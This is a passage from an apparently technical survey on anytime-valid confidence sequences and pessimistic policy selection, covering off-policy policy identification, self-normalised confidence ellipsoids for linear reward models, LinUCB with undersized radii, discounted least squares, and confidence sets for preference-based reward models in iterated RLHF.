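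In *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, Molitor (2026) studies an analyst who has a finite list of policies but no control over data collection, such as one working for a health system whose treatment rules are set by regulation. Each of the $m$ policies gets an off-policy confidence sequence with an error probability of $\delta/m$. At any time, the analyst keeps the policies whose upper bound is at least the highest lower bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this procedure never eliminates the best policy. If all the intervals are correct, no lower bound can exceed the best policy's true value, and that policy's upper bound can't fall below it.

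When one policy is left, the analyst has identified the best. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best policies, this takes a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{\ln m + \ln\ln(1/\Delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

A longer list therefore adds little to the time, but halving the gap roughly quadruples it. The result assumes that the running variance grows at most linearly in $t$, which is true if all propensities stay above some minimum. A bandit that gradually stops choosing some actions may violate this assumption. The confidence sequences then remain valid, but the analyst may wait much longer for an answer.

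Molitor compared early stopping with experiments whose size was fixed in advance to find the best of ten policies with 90 per cent probability. Early stopping saved about 20 per cent of the sample on average when the true gap was 25 per cent larger than the planners had assumed, and around 60 to 80 per cent when it was two to three times as large. The simulations didn't include plans that assumed too large a gap.

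The method also worked on data from a real adaptive experiment, in which 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria each received one of eight treatments meant to reduce the sharing of misinformation. Each candidate policy gave everyone the same treatment. The analysis eliminated video training and one set of fact-checking tips after about 1,000 users, and three more policies, including no treatment, by about 13,000. The three left at the end were a reminder to consider accuracy, a pledge and a set of tips from Facebook. The original study had singled out the reminder and the Facebook tips as the most effective.

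So even this large experiment did not identify a single best policy. A pessimist doesn't need to identify it, and can use the remaining policy with the highest lower bound. Collecting more data to find the best policy is worthwhile only if someone needs to know which one it is, beyond having a good one to use. Molitor's method also assumes that each policy's value is constant, which could be false if users grow tired of a treatment.

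### Designing experiments that keep exploring

All these methods depend on propensities that someone else chose. A team that controls the experiment can keep them from getting too small. Liang and Bojinov (2024), in *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a mixture adaptive design, which assigns some users at random and leaves the rest to any bandit algorithm. With $K$ treatments, the propensity of treatment $a$ in round $t$ is

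$$e_t(a) = \frac{\epsilon_t}{K} + (1-\epsilon_t)\,p_t(a),$$

where $p_t(a)$ is the bandit's own probability and $\epsilon_t$ is the share of random assignment. Every propensity is then positive, so weighting works even with UCB1.

Liang and Bojinov prove that the random share can shrink to zero, if it does so more slowly than $t^{-1/4}$, and an asymptotic confidence sequence for the average difference between two treatments will still shrink to zero width. If the true average difference settles at a nonzero value, the sequence eventually excludes zero. They treat each participant's possible outcomes as fixed numbers, so the sequence covers the average effect on the people in the experiment, and this effect may drift. The proof also requires bounded outcomes and enough continuing variation in the estimates.

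With $\epsilon_t = t^{-0.24}$, the design assigns the 10,000th user at random with probability 11 per cent, and about 1,440 of the first 10,000 users in total. Compared with following the bandit's own choice, this lowers the expected successes in each round by at most $\epsilon_t$ times half the difference between the treatments' success rates. If those rates are 60 and 80 per cent, the total loss over the first 10,000 users is at most about 144 successes, out of the 8,000 expected from always using the better treatment.

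Liang and Bojinov simulated this case and two others, using Thompson sampling for 10,000 rounds with 100 repetitions each. Intervals from the mixture design excluded zero much sooner than those from Thompson sampling alone, which in many runs never did, and the design's average reward soon approached that of Thompson sampling. At least 95 per cent of the mixture design's intervals contained the true effect, while plain Thompson sampling fell short of this when the treatments differed. But they averaged coverage over rounds, which is a weaker test than anytime validity because a sequence that missed the true effect in 5 per cent of rounds in every run would pass.

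When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an analyst can instead apply the exact off-policy sequences to such a log. For a treatment that the bandit has abandoned, the variance of the scores can grow like $t^{0.24}$, so the interval shrinks roughly like $t^{-0.38}$ instead of $t^{-0.5}$. The rate matches the one in Jin and colleagues' adaptive theorem with $\gamma = 0.24$. Halving the width takes about six times as much data, instead of four times as much with a constant random share.

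Random assignment gives some users treatments that are clearly bad. This is necessary for estimating the difference between a good treatment and a bad one, but pessimistic policy learning only requires overlap with the best policy. Jin and colleagues suggest concentrating exploration on actions that might still be best, guided by outside data or by the uncertainty in current estimates. They leave the design of such experiments to future work.

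## Confidence sets for reward models with shared parameters

Arm-by-arm confidence sequences need many records of each arm, and propensity weighting needs many records that match the policy. But a language model can write so many different answers that almost none appears in the data twice. Reward models address this by describing each answer with a list of features and learning a weight for how much each feature adds to the reward, so ratings of some answers carry information about others. An error in one learned weight then distorts the estimate for every answer with that feature, so a pessimistic method needs a confidence set for all the weights together.

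In the simplest model, an option is a vector $x$ of $d$ features, and its observed reward is

$$y = x^\top\theta^* + \eta,$$

where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of weights and $\eta$ is noise. Zhu and colleagues' analysis of RLHF also assumes a linear reward, although it learns from comparisons instead of scores. If a set contains $\theta^*$, then the lowest value of $x^\top\theta$ over all $\theta$ in the set is a lower bound on the true reward of option $x$. One correct set therefore gives correct lower bounds for every possible option, including options that nobody has tried.

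### The self-normalised ellipsoid

The standard confidence set for reward models with shared parameters is from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári's *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011). They used the method of mixtures, with a gambler who bets on directions in feature space instead of on a single mean.

Suppose an algorithm has tried options $x_1,\dots,x_t$, choosing each one by any rule that uses only earlier results. The noise is sub-Gaussian with constant $\sigma$, whatever the history. Let

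$$V_t = rI + \sum_{s\le t}x_sx_s^\top, \qquad \hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{s\le t}x_sy_s.$$

The estimate $\hat\theta_t$ comes from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of strength $r$ on large weights. The matrix $V_t$ measures how much data there is in each direction. Substituting the formula for $y$ gives the error of the estimate:

$$\hat\theta_t - \theta^* = V_t^{-1}(S_t - r\theta^*), \qquad S_t = \sum_{s\le t}\eta_sx_s.$$

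The main task is to bound the accumulated noise $S_t$. For any fixed vector $u$, define

$$M_t(u) = \exp\left(\frac{u^\top S_t}{\sigma} - \frac12\sum_{s\le t}(u^\top x_s)^2\right).$$

Each new observation multiplies $M_t(u)$ by $\exp\big(u^\top x_s\,\eta_s/\sigma - \tfrac12(u^\top x_s)^2\big)$. The algorithm chose $x_s$ before the noise $\eta_s$ occurred, so by the noise assumption this factor has mean at most 1 given $x_s$ and the earlier data, which makes $M_t(u)$ a supermartingale.

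The gambler now splits the initial pound among all directions $u$, in proportion to a normal density with mean 0 and covariance $I/r$. Combining this density with $M_t(u)$ gives the exponent $u^\top S_t/\sigma - \tfrac12u^\top V_tu$. Completing the square turns it into

$$\frac{S_t^\top V_t^{-1}S_t}{2\sigma^2} - \frac12\left(u-\frac{V_t^{-1}S_t}{\sigma}\right)^{\!\top} V_t\left(u-\frac{V_t^{-1}S_t}{\sigma}\right).$$

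The first term does not involve $u$, and the second integrates to a constant divided by $\sqrt{\det V_t}$. The total wealth is

$$M_t = \sqrt{\frac{r^d}{\det V_t}}\;\exp\left(\frac{S_t^\top V_t^{-1}S_t}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

By Ville's inequality, the total wealth stays below $1/\delta$ forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. Write $\|x\|_A = \sqrt{x^\top Ax}$ for the length of a vector as measured by a matrix $A$. Solving for the noise gives

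$$\|S_t\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac1\delta + \ln\frac{\det V_t}{r^d}} \quad\text{for every } t.$$

With one feature that always equals 1, this is exactly the noise bound behind the normal-mixture sequence, and $r$ is the same tuning constant.

The ridge penalty also pulls the estimate towards zero. If the true weights have length at most $B$, this adds at most $\sqrt r\,B$ to the error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, $\theta^*$ always lies in the ellipsoid

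$$\|\theta - \hat\theta_t\|_{V_t} \le \beta_t, \qquad \beta_t = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac1\delta + \ln\frac{\det V_t}{r^d}} + \sqrt r\,B.$$

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide in the others. "Self-normalised" means that the noise is measured against $V_t$, which is computed from the same data.

### A lower bound for any option

The lowest value of $x^\top\theta$ over the ellipsoid has a simple formula:

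$$L_t(x) = x^\top\hat\theta_t - \beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

The factor $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ is roughly the textbook standard error of $x^\top\hat\theta_t$, in units of $\sigma$. The radius $\beta_t$ is the number of these standard errors that the pessimist subtracts. All the bounds hold simultaneously, so a pessimist who maximises $L_t(x)$ loses at most $2\beta_t\|x^*\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ relative to the best option $x^*$.

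The method needs no propensities and works with deterministic algorithms such as UCB1, because it uses the linear model to predict rewards where the log has no matching records. Propensity weighting does not assume a linear model. If the true reward is not linear in the features, the ellipsoid can shrink around the wrong weights.

The assumption about noise is easier to relax. Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas (2026), in *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*, derive time-uniform bounds that use the variance of the noise as well as its range, and others that allow heavier-tailed noise. Their supermartingale tracks the length of the normalised noise without a mixture over directions. The bounds don't depend explicitly on the number of features, so they also apply to models with infinitely many.

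### A worked example

Suppose there are 10 features and 10,000 observations, and that $\sigma$, $r$, $B$ and the maximum length of an option are all 1. The determinant is largest when the data are spread evenly over all directions, so

$$\ln\frac{\det V_t}{r^d} \le d\ln\left(1+\frac{t}{rd}\right) = 10\ln(1001) \approx 69.1.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is at most $\sqrt{6.0+69.1}+1 \approx 9.7$. An earlier bound that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues set out to improve would give about 500.

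The table compares this with textbook intervals for normal noise and options fixed in advance. The penalties are for an option of length 1 with evenly spread data, in which case true rewards lie between −1 and 1.

| What the bound covers | Radius | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One option named in advance, fixed design, one planned look | 1.96 | 0.06 |
| Every option, fixed design, one planned look | 4.3 | 0.14 |
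| Every option, adaptive design, every time | 9.7 | 0.31 |

The 4.3 is the square root of 18.3, the 95th percentile of a sum of ten squared standard normal variables. In a fixed design, covering every direction therefore raises the radius from 1.96 to 4.3. Of the remaining increase, 1 unit comes from the ridge penalty and the rest comes from allowing options to be chosen adaptively and requiring validity at every time. Changing $r$ hardly helps, because a stronger penalty reduces the determinant term but adds more bias. The radius is 9.8 at $r = 0.5$ and 10.4 at $r = 10$.

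The ellipsoid is a poor choice when the arms can be treated separately. Suppose the ten features are labels for ten unrelated arms with 1,000 records each. The earlier arm-by-arm formula, also with $r = 1$, gives each arm a penalty of 0.13, less than half the ellipsoid's 0.31. The ellipsoid does better for options that combine many features. For an option of length 1 that mixes all ten equally, the weighted sum of the separate penalties is 0.42, while the ellipsoid's penalty is still 0.31.

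### The price of an adaptive design

In a fixed design, someone interested in a single option can avoid most of the extra width shown in the table. This may not be possible in an adaptive design, because Lattimore (2023) proved in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* that the determinant term can be unavoidable even for one direction chosen in advance.

Lattimore's proof uses two hypotheses. Under the first, every weight is zero. Under the second, the first weight is 1 and the others are drawn from a normal distribution. All the features except the first follow a schedule fixed in advance. At each moment, an adversary estimates the other weights as if the second hypothesis were true, and sets the first feature to cancel their predicted contribution to the reward. Both hypotheses then predict a reward of zero. Lattimore shows that the odds between them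 stay at 50:50 however long the experiment runs, even though the textbook standard error keeps shrinking. No estimate of the first weight can therefore do better than guessing one half.

When the scheduled features are spread evenly and $r = 1$, the best possible mean squared error, measured in squared standard errors, is

$$\frac14\left(1 + d\ln\left(1+\frac nd\right) - d + \frac{d^2}{d+n}\right),$$

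where $d$ is the number of scheduled features and $n$ is the length of the experiment. For ten features in total and $n = 10{,}000$, this equals 13.8. A typical error is therefore 3.7 standard errors, compared with about 1 in a fixed design. The error grows with $\ln n$, so the much slower $\ln\ln n$ growth that is possible for a single mean is impossible with two or more features. Two published papers, one of them co-written by Lattimore, had claimed otherwise because of a mistake in their proofs.

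The proof treats time as continuous, but Lattimore also simulated ordinary observations. In 1,000 runs with two features and 100,000 observations each, the estimates of the first weight clustered around 1, although its true value was 0.

*Near-Optimal Inference in Adaptive Linear Regression* (Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) proved a lower bound for ordinary observations. *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) restates this result as showing that, when $n$ is at least of order $d^3$, an adaptive design can force the mean squared error for a single weight, measured in squared standard errors, up to order $d\ln n$. In a fixed design, this error is 1.

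Lin and colleagues then consider the case where only $k$ of the features depend on earlier results and the rest are independent draws from one distribution. Ordinary least squares, after centring the data if necessary, estimates the weights on these $k$ features with an error of order $k\ln n$, however many other features there are. Their example is a trial in which a doctor's choice of treatment depends on a few items in a long health record. The result requires the other features to be independent of the adaptive ones, so it would not cover a reward model whose features all depend on which answer the algorithm chose.

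Khamaru and colleagues offer another way to narrow the intervals. They correct the least-squares estimate with a weighted sum of its prediction errors, choosing each weight before seeing the corresponding result. The corrected estimate is approximately normal in large samples, even for many unstable data-collection algorithms. But the intervals are valid only for a single planned analysis, so they don't protect someone who stops early.

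More flexible models can require a larger confidence radius. Kernel methods act like linear models with infinitely many features, most of which have only a small effect. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, studied a family of such models in which the determinant term grows like a power of $n$. They proved that the radius must grow at the same rate as the standard bound. For one member of the family, this rate is $n^{1/4}$, so the radius doubles with every sixteenfold increase in data. In a fixed design, logarithmic growth is enough under suitable conditions. Their result settles, for this family, a question that Lattimore had answered only in continuous time. The question remains open for two of the most popular types of kernel.

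All these lower bounds are for the worst-case design, which real bandit algorithms aren't built to produce. Lattimore suspects that some algorithms produce nearly predictable designs, which could allow tighter bounds. An analyst applying pessimism can't rely on this when the algorithm that produced the log is unknown.

### LinUCB with invalid confidence sets

LinUCB is the optimistic counterpart of the pessimistic rule. It repeatedly chooses the option with the highest value of

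$$x^\top\hat\theta_t + \alpha\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

The usual analysis sets $\alpha$ to a valid radius $\beta$. In practice a much smaller $\alpha$ can work better, and Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, explain why. If the set of options is curved, with no corners or flat faces, they prove that LinUCB's regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

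$$\frac{\alpha^2+\beta^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{dT}$$

for any fixed $\alpha > 0$, up to very slowly growing factors and a constant that depends on the shape. The average loss per round therefore shrinks to zero even if the confidence sets almost never contain $\theta^*$.

The reason is easiest to see when the options form a ball. The best option then points in the same direction as the weights, so a small change in the weights slightly changes the best option. The bonus is largest in directions with little data, so it tilts the algorithm's choice towards them. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that after a short initial period, the amount of data in even the least explored direction grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt t$. The error in the weights then shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/4}$. On a curved set, the loss from a slightly wrong choice is proportional to the square of this error, or $t^{-1/2}$,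 and these losses add up to about $\sqrt T$.

They simulated this with 10 features, 16,300 rounds and a valid radius of 20. With $\alpha = 5$, the confidence set missed $\theta^*$ in about three quarters of rounds, but regret was about 40 per cent lower than with the valid radius. With $\alpha = 1.25$ or less, the set missed $\theta^*$ in almost every round, and regret still grew only like $\sqrt t$.

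This mechanism fails when the set of options has corners. In their counterexample, the options form a diamond with corners at $(\pm1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\tfrac12)$, and the true weights are $(\tfrac14, 1)$. The best option is $(0, \tfrac12)$, worth 0.5, while $(1, 0)$ is worth 0.25. With $r = 1$ and $\alpha = 3/16$, LinUCB first tries one of the longer options, $(\pm1, 0)$, because their bonus is larger. If it then estimates the value of $(1, 0)$ at about 0.25, it keeps choosing that option, because the untried best option has an estimate of 0 and a bonus of only 0.09. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1/8, LinUCB never tries the best option in at least 49 per cent of runs, and it loses at least 0.25 in every round of those runs. The same holds for any smaller $\alpha$.

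### Whether a pessimist can use a smaller radius

It is tempting to conclude that a pessimist could also subtract less than a valid bound requires. To see what this would cost, suppose that every estimate is within $\beta\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$ of the truth, but the pessimist subtracts only $\alpha\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$, with $\alpha < \beta$. Repeating the earlier three-step proof for the chosen option $\hat x$ gives

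$$\text{loss} \le (\alpha+\beta)\|x^*\|_{V^{-1}} + (\beta-\alpha)\|\hat x\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta$, the second term disappears and the loss is again at most twice the best option's penalty. With a smaller $\alpha$, the loss also depends on how uncertain the chosen option is, which pessimism is meant to prevent.

LinUCB can tolerate such a term because it tries the option it chooses. The new data reduce the uncertainty about that option, so the algorithm can't keep making the same large mistake. A pessimistic algorithm with a fixed log chooses once and gets no new data to correct it. Suppose that in the ten-feature example the valid radius is $\beta = 9.7$, the smaller radius is $\alpha = 2.4$, and the best option has 1,000 records while the chosen one has 10, each along its own feature. The valid radius then guarantees a loss of at most 0.61. The smaller radius guarantees only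 a loss of at most 2.6, which is useless because rewards can't differ by more than 2.

A pessimist who keeps acting and updating is only partly better off. If an option's lower bound is above its true value, choosing that option will eventually reveal the mistake, though the pessimist takes losses in the meantime. If a good option's estimate is too low, the pessimist may never try it. The argument for curved sets doesn't help here because it depends on adding the bonus. A pessimist subtracts it, which steers choices away from the directions with the least data.

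The two methods also serve different purposes. An algorithm can have low regret even if its bounds are often wrong, as long as the errors do little harm. But a developer who uses a lower bound to decide whether an action is safe needs that particular bound to be true.

The theorem does help an analyst who applies pessimism to a log collected by LinUCB. If the options form a curved set, the amount of data in every direction keeps growing, even if LinUCB used a radius that was too small. The analyst can then compute bounds with the valid radius, and these will become tight for every option. The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of options, such as a list of candidate answers, because a finite set has corners like the diamond's.

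Facts about the log can still justify a smaller radius. In the ten-feature example, a radius of 4.3 is enough if the options were fixed in advance and the analyst looks at the data only once. If the log's history is unknown, good average performance with a small $\alpha$ is not evidence that the smaller bounds are valid.

### Discounting old data

The ellipsoid assumes that the true reward weights never change. When people's preferences drift, developers often give recent ratings more influence, for example by multiplying the influence of every old rating by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 each time a new one arrives. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate depends mostly on the last few hundred ratings.

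A widely used 2019 result claimed that a similar ellipsoid remains valid at all times under discounting, with a radius for the noise of at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac1\delta + d\ln\left(1+\frac{1}{rd(1-\gamma^2)}\right)}$$

for options of length at most 1. Unlike the ordinary radius, this one never grows beyond a fixed limit. Wu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares*, shows that the claim is false, even with one feature that always equals 1, a true weight of zero and normal noise.

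In that case, the discounted noise follows the rule

$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + \eta_t.$$

Old noise fades but new noise keeps arriving, so $S_t$ keeps fluctuating. For $S_t$ to stay between $-C$ and $C$ forever, every noise term would have to lie between $-(1+\gamma)C$ and $(1+\gamma)C$. Normal noise has a fixed chance of falling outside that range each round, so it eventually does. The discounted noise therefore exceeds any fixed limit with probability 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\sigma = r = 1$, the claimed radius levels off at 3.15, and the noise is more likely than not to exceed it within 10,000 rounds.

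The mistake in the original proof is in how the gambler divides the initial pound. In the ordinary derivation, the gambler fixes the split among directions before the first bet. Discounting changes the relative strength of the ridge penalty over time, so the proof needs a different split for each $t$. Each split gives a valid bound at its own planned time, but together they don't describe the wealth of any one gambler, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. Weighting the observations doesn't itself cause a problem if each weight is set before that observation's noise occurs and never changed afterwards.

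The discounted bound still holds at any one time chosen in advance, so a developer can make it hold at all times at once by dividing $\delta$ among them. Wu gives time $t$ a share of $\delta/(2t(1+\ln t)^2)$. In the example, this raises the radius at round 10,000 from 3.15 to 6.2. If the developer knows that the experiment will end at round 10,000, equal shares give a radius of 5.3. Wu also proves that, for any valid bound fixed in advance, the largest radius over $T$ rounds must grow at least on the order of $\sqrt{\ln(T/\delta)}$.

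Wu lists seven later papers whose proofs use the false bound. Their algorithms may still work, and where only the radius needs to change, their regret guarantees change by at most logarithmic factors. In Wu's example, the uncorrected lower bound is certain to fail eventually if a pessimist monitors a discounted reward model indefinitely. The corrected radius covers only the noise. If preferences have changed, older ratings also pull the estimate towards the old weights, and bounding that error requires a separate assumption about how fast preferences can drift.

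## Pessimism in iterated RLHF

The linear reward models described so far learn from scores, but in RLHF, raters usually say only which of two answers they prefer. Developers also tend to iterate, using each new model to generate the answers for the next batch of comparisons, so almost every comparison after the first batch depends on earlier ones.

### Where earlier results enter the loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the loop as an algorithm. One round has four steps:

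1. The current policy generates two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. Raters pick the better answer in each pair.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the comparisons from this round, or from all rounds so far.
4. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

Earlier labels influence which answers the policy generates, just as the first toss in the first coin game determined whether there was a second. If the first raters happened to reject the few answers that used bullet points, the policy stops using bullet points, and later raters may never correct the mistake.

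Developers may also choose which pairs to send to raters, for instance those with the closest scores. A confidence sequence remains valid if the developer chooses pairs before seeing their labels, but not if the developer discards pairs afterwards. Suppose each rater has a 70 per cent chance of preferring answer A to answer B, and the developer asks two raters and keeps the pair only if they agree. Answer A then wins 84 per cent of the remaining pairs.

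The decision to stop training can also depend on results. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tracks the share of answers that are statistical outliers compared with the model's answers before reinforcement learning, and suggests stopping early when that share rises.

Finally, someone has to choose which checkpoint (saved version of the policy) to keep. Wolf and colleagues evaluated their policies every 300 steps during 6,000 steps of training, which gives 20 checkpoints per round. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their estimates had independent normal errors, the highest estimate would be too high by 1.87 standard errors on average.

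### A confidence set for preferences

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns rewards into probabilities of winning a comparison. If answer $y$ to prompt $x$ has reward $r(x,y)$, then

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

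Let $\ell_t(r)$ be the log-likelihood of a candidate reward function $r$, meaning the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the first $t$ labels. Suppose there are $N$ candidates, one of which is true, and give each a prior weight of $1/N$. By the earlier result on posterior weights, the true candidate's weight stays above $\delta/N$ forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its likelihood is then always more than $\delta/N$ times the highest likelihood, so the set

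$$C_t = \Big\{r : \ell_t(r) > \max_g \ell_t(g) - \ln\frac{N}{\delta}\Big\}$$

contains the true reward function at all times with at least that probability. As before, this holds whatever rule generates the answers and chooses the pairs, so the set stays valid in every round of the loop.

For example, suppose raters have compared answers B and C with a baseline answer A. The intervals below use a uniform prior on each win rate instead of a finite list of candidates. With at least 95 per cent probability, both intervals contain their true win rates at all times.

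| Answer | Wins against A | Estimated reward above A | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 140 of 200 | 0.85 | 0.32 to 1.41 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 2.20 | −0.33 to 8.39 |

A greedy learner picks C, which could be worse than A, while a pessimistic learner picks B, which beats A at least 58 per cent of the time if B's interval is correct.

The finite-list version is useless for a large neural network. The smaller reward models in Wolf and colleagues' experiments have 70 million parameters. If each parameter takes 16 bits, counting every possible network makes $\ln N$ about 780 million. Four rounds of 1,000 comparisons can't rule out even a network that gives every answer the same reward, because its log-likelihood is at most 2,773 below the maximum. A useful set needs a much smaller class of reward functions, such as weighted sums of a few features fixed in advance.

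### Optimising against the worst plausible reward model

A pessimist can choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function in the set:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\;\min_{r \in C_t}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

The averages are also over prompts. The calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ provides a baseline, like answer A, because we can learn only differences from the data. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

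The minimum is a lower bound on the policy's value whenever the set contains the true reward function. The earlier loss guarantee for learners with only lower bounds then applies to every checkpoint in every round. But a developer who estimates the averages from a sample of prompts also has to allow for sampling error.

Searching the whole set is too expensive for a language model. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cheaper method called value-incentivised preference optimisation. For a fixed dataset, it chooses the reward function that minimises

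$$-\ell_t(r) + \alpha\,\max_\pi J(r,\pi),$$

where $J(r,\pi)$ is the expression in braces above. Among reward functions that explain the labels about equally well, this favours one under which no policy improves much on the baseline. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives an optimistic method for collecting new data. In either case, the problem reduces to direct preference optimisation with one extra term. The pessimistic version raises the probability of the calibration policy's answers, and the optimistic version lowers it.

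Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, explain that each value of $\alpha$ in the optimistic version corresponds to searching a confidence set of reward functions whose log-likelihood is within some distance $B$ of the maximum. The pessimistic version has the same structure. Its set is valid if $B$ is at least $\ln(N/\delta)$, but a developer who tunes $\alpha$ for performance has no reason to expect $B$ to be that large.

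Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that without the calibration term, an optimistic bonus under KL regularisation leaves the resulting policies unchanged. Training can increase the bonus by raising every answer's reward equally, which affects neither the labels' likelihood nor the policy. The same argument applies to a pessimistic penalty.

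### One set for collecting data and for deployment

In the example with three answers, an optimist would collect more comparisons of C, because its upper bound is much higher than B's. If C is bad, the new labels will show it. A mistake in the deployed policy affects users and may produce no labels. So the developer can use the upper ends of the intervals to choose what to compare and the lower ends to choose what to deploy. Both uses rely on the same event, that the set contains the truth, so they don't need separate shares of $\delta$.

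The new comparisons can still be uninformative. Li and Yan give an example in which one answer has reward 1, two others have reward 0, and the calibration policy mostly gives the good answer. The optimistic method favours the two bad answers because their rewards relative to the good one are uncertain. But it draws both answers in each pair from the same policy, so it mostly compares the bad answers with each other. With probability at least 16 per cent, it loses at least 1/2 in every round from the second to about round $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

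Their remedy draws one answer from the current policy and the other from the previous one, and uses the current policy for calibration. They prove that the total loss then grows at most like $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with only polynomial dependence on the other parameters. For $\beta = 0.02$, this is about $T^{0.505}$. The theorem covers a list of possible answers to a single prompt.

### Which guarantees allow adaptive comparisons

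Most theorems about pessimism in RLHF, including those of Zhu and colleagues, assume a fixed dataset. Theorems that allow adaptively collected comparisons mostly concern optimistic or greedy learners, and bound the total loss during learning.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves results of both kinds for a learner that treats its estimated reward function as correct. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers KL and many other penalties. It gives an optimistic algorithm whose bonus is based on a confidence set, and proves that the algorithm's total loss grows only logarithmically.

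| Method and source | Comparisons | What the theorem bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, Zhu and colleagues | Fixed dataset | Loss of one chosen policy |
| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | Independent draws | KL-regularised loss of one chosen policy |
| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | Adaptive, for a planned number of rounds | Total KL-regularised loss |
| Optimistic, Chen and colleagues | Adaptive | Total KL-regularised loss |
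| Optimistic, Li and Yan | Adaptive, one prompt | Total KL-regularised loss |

No row of the table covers a developer who pools comparisons from several rounds and then deploys a pessimistic policy. The likelihood-based set covers this case in principle, because the max-min guarantee requires only a valid set. But, as in a bandit, the guarantee is useful only when there is enough data on a good policy.

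### The case for greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues argue that KL regularisation makes confidence bounds unnecessary in the algorithm. In each round, their learner fits a reward function $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood and samples an answer from

$$\hat\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\,\hat r(x,y)}, \qquad \eta = 1/\beta.$$

It draws the second answer from the reference policy. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that prompts are independent draws from one distribution, and that a finite list of candidates includes the true reward function.

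Two properties of the regularised problem explain why this works. The first is that no answer's probability can differ from its probability under the reference policy by more than a factor of $e^\eta$. With $\eta = 1$, the learner produces every answer at least 37 per cent as often as the reference policy does, so a few unlucky labels can't make it stop producing a good answer.

Second, small errors in the rewards cause little loss. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the regularised objective, the loss of $\hat\pi$ is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is at most $\eta$ times an average squared error in the rewards. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the estimated reward is 0.1 higher for one of them. With $\eta = 1$, the loss is about 0.00125, and halving the error divides the loss by four. Reward errors typically shrink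 like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons, so the loss shrinks like $1/n$. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such fast rates to the strong concavity of the regularised objective.

Wu and colleagues prove that the total regularised loss over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$e^{\eta}\,d\,\ln(NT/\delta).$$

The eluder dimension $d$ measures how long a sequence of answers can be when earlier data leave each new answer's reward uncertain. Without regularisation, the worst-case total loss grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$. The detailed proof gives a factor of $\eta e^{2\eta}$, which is larger than $e^\eta$. With a fixed dataset of independent comparisons that covers the reference policy's answers well, the learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to $\eta e^{2\eta}/\varepsilon$ to bring the loss below $\varepsilon$.

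The experiments are small simulations with six possible answers, five features and $\eta = 1$, repeated five times. The greedy learner's total loss was slightly higher than the optimistic learners' but grew at nearly the same rate. It also converged with $\eta = 2$ and $\eta = 3$.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension from the bound but add a factor of $\ln T$. They find that the greedy learner has a better guarantee than the optimistic learner when regularisation is strong, and a worse one when it is weak.

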